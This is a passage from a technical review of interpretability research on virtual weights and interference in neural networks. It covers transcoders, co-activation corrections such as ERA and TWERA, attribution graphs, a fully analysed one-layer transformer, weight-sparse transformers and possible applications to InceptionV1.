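In a stream with two dimensions, for example, a feature for computer code might add (1, 0) and a feature for Arabic text (0.6, 0.8). A target that helps to continue lines of code has input weights of (1, 0) and fires only if its sum is above 0.7. Its virtual weights are 1 from the code feature and 0.6 from the Arabic feature. When only the Arabic feature is active, with an activity of 1, the target's sum is 0.6 and it stays off. The weight of 0.6 is exact, because the Arabic feature adds that much to the sum. But if Arabic text never appears within code, deleting the weight would not change what the model does.

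With enough features, some of these accidental weights will be large. Two random vectors of length 1 in a 256-dimensional stream typically have a dot product of about 1/16, positive or negative. A set of 4,096 such vectors has about 8.4 million pairs, and the largest dot product among them is likely to be around 1/3.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* separates geometry from use with a formula for two concepts $i$ and $j$ that share a space:

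$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between the directions of two concepts, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both concepts are active at once, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activities when both are active. A virtual weight is also an overlap, between the direction the source adds to the stream and the direction the target responds to, but it has no factor corresponding to $\pi_{ij}$ or $M_{ij}$.

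### Transcoder features

Because most neurons in language models are hard to interpret, much of this work calculates virtual weights between transcoder features. A transcoder is a network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It has many more units, called features, than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. A transcoder replaces the layer's computation, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the layer's activity.

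For an input $x$, the feature activities $a$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}$ are

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it is above a trained threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each feature has an encoder vector of input weights and a decoder vector of output weights. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. This product doesn't have to account for the MLP's activation function, because the transcoder has replaced the MLP.

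Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature then has a separate decoder vector for each of those layers, and the virtual weight uses their sum over the layers before the target:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

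Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. They trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When the features replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, its top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test texts, which excluded very easy predictions. Virtual weights between these features therefore describe an approximation of the model.

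### A toy model with known answers

To study unwanted weights, it helps to know what the right ones would be. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used a small network that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The virtual weights between the features are $U = W^\top W$. A network with a dimension for every feature could connect each feature only to itself, which would make $U$ the identity matrix. This network has only 20 dimensions, so $U$ has a rank of at most 20 and some of its 9,900 off-diagonal entries can't be zero. The network can still work despite these nonzero entries because each feature is active on only 2% of inputs, and any given pair is active together on about 0.04%.

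They considered two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have in an uncompressed network. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it would not make the loss worse. If compression shrinks a useful weight from 1 to 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second. Later work mostly uses the effect on the loss.

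Retraining the network from a different random start was another way to tell real weights from interference weights. The real weights were similar in both networks, but the interference weights were independent.

In this first network, size alone was a fairly good guide to which weights were real. The researchers knew from earlier work on language models that real and interference weights can overlap in size, so they built a harder case. The new network represented 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to calculate $\text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, for a matrix $A$ with few nonzero entries, instead of copying its input. Here real and interference weights often had the same size. Measuring each weight's effect on the loss would still separate them, but a large model has far too many pairs of features for that. The researchers therefore tried scores that needed less computation, based on the weight's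 size, its average effect, or how often it had any effect. These scores looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they kept than by how many real weights they found. Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used the harder network to test a method that learns which weights to keep. The test removed all but the highest-scoring weights and measured the loss, so the result also reflected how removals affect each other. The learned scores separated the weights more cleanly than other methods did, and removing some of the interference lowered the network's loss.

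### Correcting weights by co-activation

Crowding also shows up in larger models. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature in the 18-layer model that makes it name a game, and found that many of its largest virtual weights connected it to unrelated features. They tried to correct this by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. For source $i$ and target $j$, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

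$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\; V_{ij},$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average amount that the source contributes to the target over the direct route, counting only the occasions when the target fires. Dunefsky and colleagues had calculated the same quantity in earlier work on transcoders.

Features often respond to several unrelated things when their activity is low, so a variant called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more importance to cases where the target is strongly active:

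$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

Both corrections remove the 0.6 weight from the Arabic feature to the target, because the two are never active at the same time. For the game feature, sorting by TWERA moved many unrelated connections down the list but kept two sensible ones that already had large virtual weights, one from another game-naming feature and one from an ultimate frisbee feature.

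Besides filtering virtual weights, TWERA gave high scores to some extremely small ones because the two features were so often active together. The ranking therefore depends heavily on correlations between features and on the texts used to measure those correlations.

Both formulas can miss inhibition. Suppose a source has a virtual weight of −5 into a target and turns it off every time. The two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero, just as they are for a weight that never has any effect. This matters in practice because inhibition is part of the same research's account of why Haiku sometimes invents facts, in which features for known people and topics suppress a "can't answer" feature.

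The researchers also checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because the sample may have missed rare texts in which the connections matter. For large negative weights, a lack of joint activity would be even weaker evidence of interference, because successful inhibition also produces it.

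Studying a narrow task made the raw weights easier to interpret. The researchers gave a model 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked only at features that were active on at least 10 of the problems. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 excited features for sums that end in 5.

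### Influence over every path on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues did most of their analysis on one prompt at a time, partly to avoid interference weights. Their attribution graphs contain the features active on the prompt, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each edge is the source's activity multiplied by its weight into the target. The weight includes routes through attention heads, with the attention patterns and normalization divisors held at their values for that prompt.

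An edge covers only the direct effect, so they also calculated an influence matrix that includes paths through other features. They took the absolute value of every edge and divided it by the total entering the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, $A^2$ contains the products of shares along all two-step paths, $A^3$ those along all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

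$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series comes to an end because the graph has no loops.

For example, suppose a target receives 3 from a source $s$ and −1 from a middle feature $m$, and that $m$ receives 2 from $s$ and 2 from another source $u$. The target's shares are 3/4 for $s$ and 1/4 for $m$, and $m$'s shares are 1/2 each. The influence of $s$ is 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8, and the influence of $u$ is 1/8. In a graph with one hidden layer and no direct edges, this calculation is the same as Garson's algorithm from 1991, with each weight multiplied by the activity of its source. Both methods have the drawback of ignoring signs. In the example, $s$ excites the target directly and inhibits it through $m$, but both paths increase its influence.

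To test these numbers, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the relative change in each later feature. The Spearman correlation between the influence and the size of the change was 0.72, where 1 would mean both put the pairs of features in the same order. Influence also predicted the size of a removal's effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activity did.

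Some of the agreement may come from the experiment's design. The researchers point out that if attention patterns are frozen, this kind of experiment almost forces direct effects to match the graph. They also blocked some of the knock-on effects by applying each removal over a short range of layers and fixing the MLP outputs there. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the transcoder-based copy and the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew significantly over later layers.

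A transcoder can also produce the right output through the wrong computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce identical results in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model, where the transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. The correlation of 0.72 is therefore good evidence about which features affect which, but weaker evidence about the paths between them.

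### All the weights of a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, studied a model small enough that they could calculate every virtual weight. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary contains 4,096 tokens, and its texts are up to 1,024 tokens long. It has no normalization, so the direct products are exact. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's errors back separately.

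The model has about 2.9 million parameters. Multiplying them out gives about 331 million virtual weights, in six families:

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| tokens and positions | output scores | 21.0 million |
| tokens and positions | features | 21.0 million |
| features | output scores | 16.8 million |
| tokens and positions, through attention | output scores | 83.9 million |
| tokens and positions, through attention | features | 83.9 million |
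| pairs of tokens or positions | attention scores | 104.9 million |

The researchers measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. If $a$ lists the amounts that a weight adds to all the output scores, and $p$ the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens, effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

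It uses a variance because adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the probabilities. For a weight $w$ from a source with activity $s$ to the score of a single token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A large weight can therefore have little effect. Suppose $w$ is 2 and $s$ is 1. If the model gives token $j$ a probability of one half, the weight contributes 0.5 to the average on that occasion. If other paths have already reduced the probability to one in a million, it contributes only 0.000002.

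Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when someone removes the weight. It is positive if the loss rises, which means that the weight was useful. For a weight to one token's score, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j \text{ is the correct token})\Big].$$

For weights into features, the researchers measured effectiveness by recalculating the feature's activity without the source, including when the feature was off. This avoided the blind spot of ERA and TWERA. For example, if a source contributes −5 and the feature's sum is −2, removing the source would raise the sum to 3. With a threshold below 3, the feature would turn on, so the weight counts as effective.

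### "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the capitalized word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting a final "E" after the token "IN", although none of its three routes to the output scores "E" highest. The top-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct route from the current token, "ely" on the attention route, and "ATION" on the MLP route. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that scores fairly high on all three.

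On the direct route, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" itself (leaving out its position) is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The last term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero. Since the weight is positive, the logarithm is always negative, so removing the weight can only improve the predictions. The researchers concluded that the weight exists only because the tokens have to share 256 dimensions. They believe it is the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring the loss.

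The weight does little harm because it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and ranks "T" first and "E" second. "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top tokens are also plausible capitalized endings.

A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest virtual weights to the Chinese full stop and to byte sequences that begin Chinese characters, raising their scores. Its most negative weights lower the scores of tokens in the Latin alphabet. These weights are helpful without correction, and sorting by effectiveness barely changed the list. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down the list, but some harmful weights still ranked among the most effective.

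A feature that fires on line breaks in code was harder to work out. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, and the weight from the line-break token itself was small. The position weights were misleading because the same positions had an opposite effect through attention, so the two routes added up to nearly a constant. Attention excited the feature similarly on line breaks and on other white space, but only the other white-space tokens had strongly negative weights into it, and this inhibition distinguished the two. The error here came from looking at one route alone, whereas in InceptionV1's boundary detector, adding the routes together made the weights cancel and hid an influence.

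### How many weights matter

Across the whole model, effectiveness was a much better guide than size to which weights could be removed. The table shows how the loss on new text changed when Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights. The original loss was 3.38 nats (units based on natural logarithms), while assigning every token equal probability would give 8.32.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss |
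|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 nats |
| 70% | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 0.070 nats |

Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level. So most of the virtual weights could be removed, but not the smallest ones, which someone reading the raw weights would have ignored.

The researchers had hoped to find a set of useful weights small enough to read like a program. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Leaving out weights whose effect couldn't be distinguished from zero, tens of percent of the sample were still helpful, which would mean tens of millions of helpful weights in the full model. The useful set looks smaller when weights are counted by how much they contribute. About 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, supplied 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6%, or 45 million, supplied 99%. Even 8 million is almost three times the number of parameters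 in the original model.

Harmful weights did less damage than you would expect from how many there were. In the sample, the total benefit of helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of harmful ones. At the highest levels of effectiveness, all the remaining weights were helpful.

The researchers suspect that the remaining complexity comes from describing the model in terms of individual tokens and features. If the model handles all French word endings alike, a single weight from one group of tokens to another could replace thousands of individual weights. But they haven't found such a description. They also note that their measurements take too much computation in large models. Even in this model, they used a sample to estimate the helpfulness of most kinds of weight.

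### Features that can be read from weights

Virtual weights have also worked for features other than the Chinese-text feature. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced WeightLens, a method that describes transcoder features without a dataset of example texts. For each feature, it collects tokens with unusually large weights into the feature, along with tokens from the descriptions of earlier features that have unusually large virtual weights into it. It then runs each candidate token through the model on its own and keeps only those that activate the feature.

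WeightLens found descriptions that passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. An automated evaluation rated its descriptions of Gemma's features about as highly as those based on example texts, and often higher for clarity. WeightLens's descriptions did worse on a score that falls when a feature also responds to things outside its description, probably because many features depend on context as well as the current token.

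A feature in layer 20 of Gemma responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights into it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The feature's virtual weights were more informative. One of the strongest came from a feature in layer 18 that also responds to "all", and the same connection appeared when the researchers traced the model's computation on a real sentence.

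The check can also reject a sensible connection. For example, a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted" has a strong virtual weight to a feature for code that draws graphs. Those words don't activate the graph-drawing feature by themselves, so WeightLens drops them. The success rates therefore measure how many features respond reliably to particular tokens, not how many virtual weights are meaningful.

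### Training with few weights

Another way to deal with interference is to train a model that has little of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

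This should leave much less room for accidental connections. If a source contributes to two random dimensions of a 2,000-dimensional stream and a target takes input from two random dimensions, the chance that they share any is about 0.2%. If they share none, their virtual weight is exactly zero.

They made up 20 simple tasks and, for each one, searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that performed equally well on ordinary code. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 weights, decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

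Another circuit tracks whether the current position in the text is inside a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full model did make these mistakes. Correctly predicting them is stronger evidence that the circuit explains the full model than the circuit's good performance.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their models are extremely inefficient and are unlikely to ever match the best dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They had some early success training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between the two.

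Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results on simple English stories, although sparse models had little or no advantage on one of three tasks. Drori then tested whether the search finds circuits that the model uses. One test replaced the correct pronouns with nonsense, so that the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, even though the model had no reason to learn this rule. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

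In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. All the examples used to search for circuits had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. Many of the circuits used the second name and failed completely on sentences with two people of the same gender. The full model got 81% on those sentences, so it must have been using a different method from those circuits.

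These results count against the search but not training with sparse weights. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones could be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

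### What could apply to InceptionV1

InceptionV1's bottlenecks create the same kind of crowding. On the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, 256 source neurons share 32 channels, so some of the expanded weights across the bottleneck could be artifacts of the sharing. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) treats the bottlenecks of convolutional networks as places where features interfere and explores designs that reduce the interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that ImageNet classifiers often calculate 1,000 scores from only a few hundred dimensions, such as 512 in ResNet-18. InceptionV1 calculates them from 1,024, so its last layer is less crowded than its bottlenecks.

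Nobody appears to have measured how many of InceptionV1's expanded weights are interference. The proportion could differ from that in a language model. Transcoder features are trained to be active rarely, while ordinary neurons in an image classifier may be active much more often, leaving fewer pairs that are never active together. An interference weight would then do harm more often, and training would be more likely to reduce it.

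A researcher could easily try a correction like ERA by multiplying each expanded weight by the source's average activity at the relevant offset when the target fires. But this correction would probably erase the most informative weights into neuron 208 of mixed3b, the detector for an absence of colour, because the colour neurons that inhibit it would rarely be active at its centre when it fires. It wouldn't help with boundary detector 345 either, since multiplying that neuron's cancelled weights by any measure of co-activation would leave them close to zero.

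Training InceptionV1 twice and comparing the results would avoid both problems, as long as someone could match neurons between the two networks. The curve detectors already allow a similar comparison within one network, because the same arc of positive weights appears, rotated, in every member of the family. Neurons outside such families, like the car detector, can't be checked this way.

Helpfulness would be the most direct test, and the 614,400 expanded weights into mixed3b's 5×5 branch are few compared with 331 million. But an expanded weight crosses the bottleneck's ReLU. Subtracting a source's activity times its virtual weight removes exactly what the source added to the target over the direct route. Doing the same with an expanded weight could remove an effect the ReLU had already blocked, and the loss might then rise even if the connection did nothing on that image. A better experiment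 would remove the source from the bottleneck's input, apply the real ReLUs, and pass the change on to only one target.
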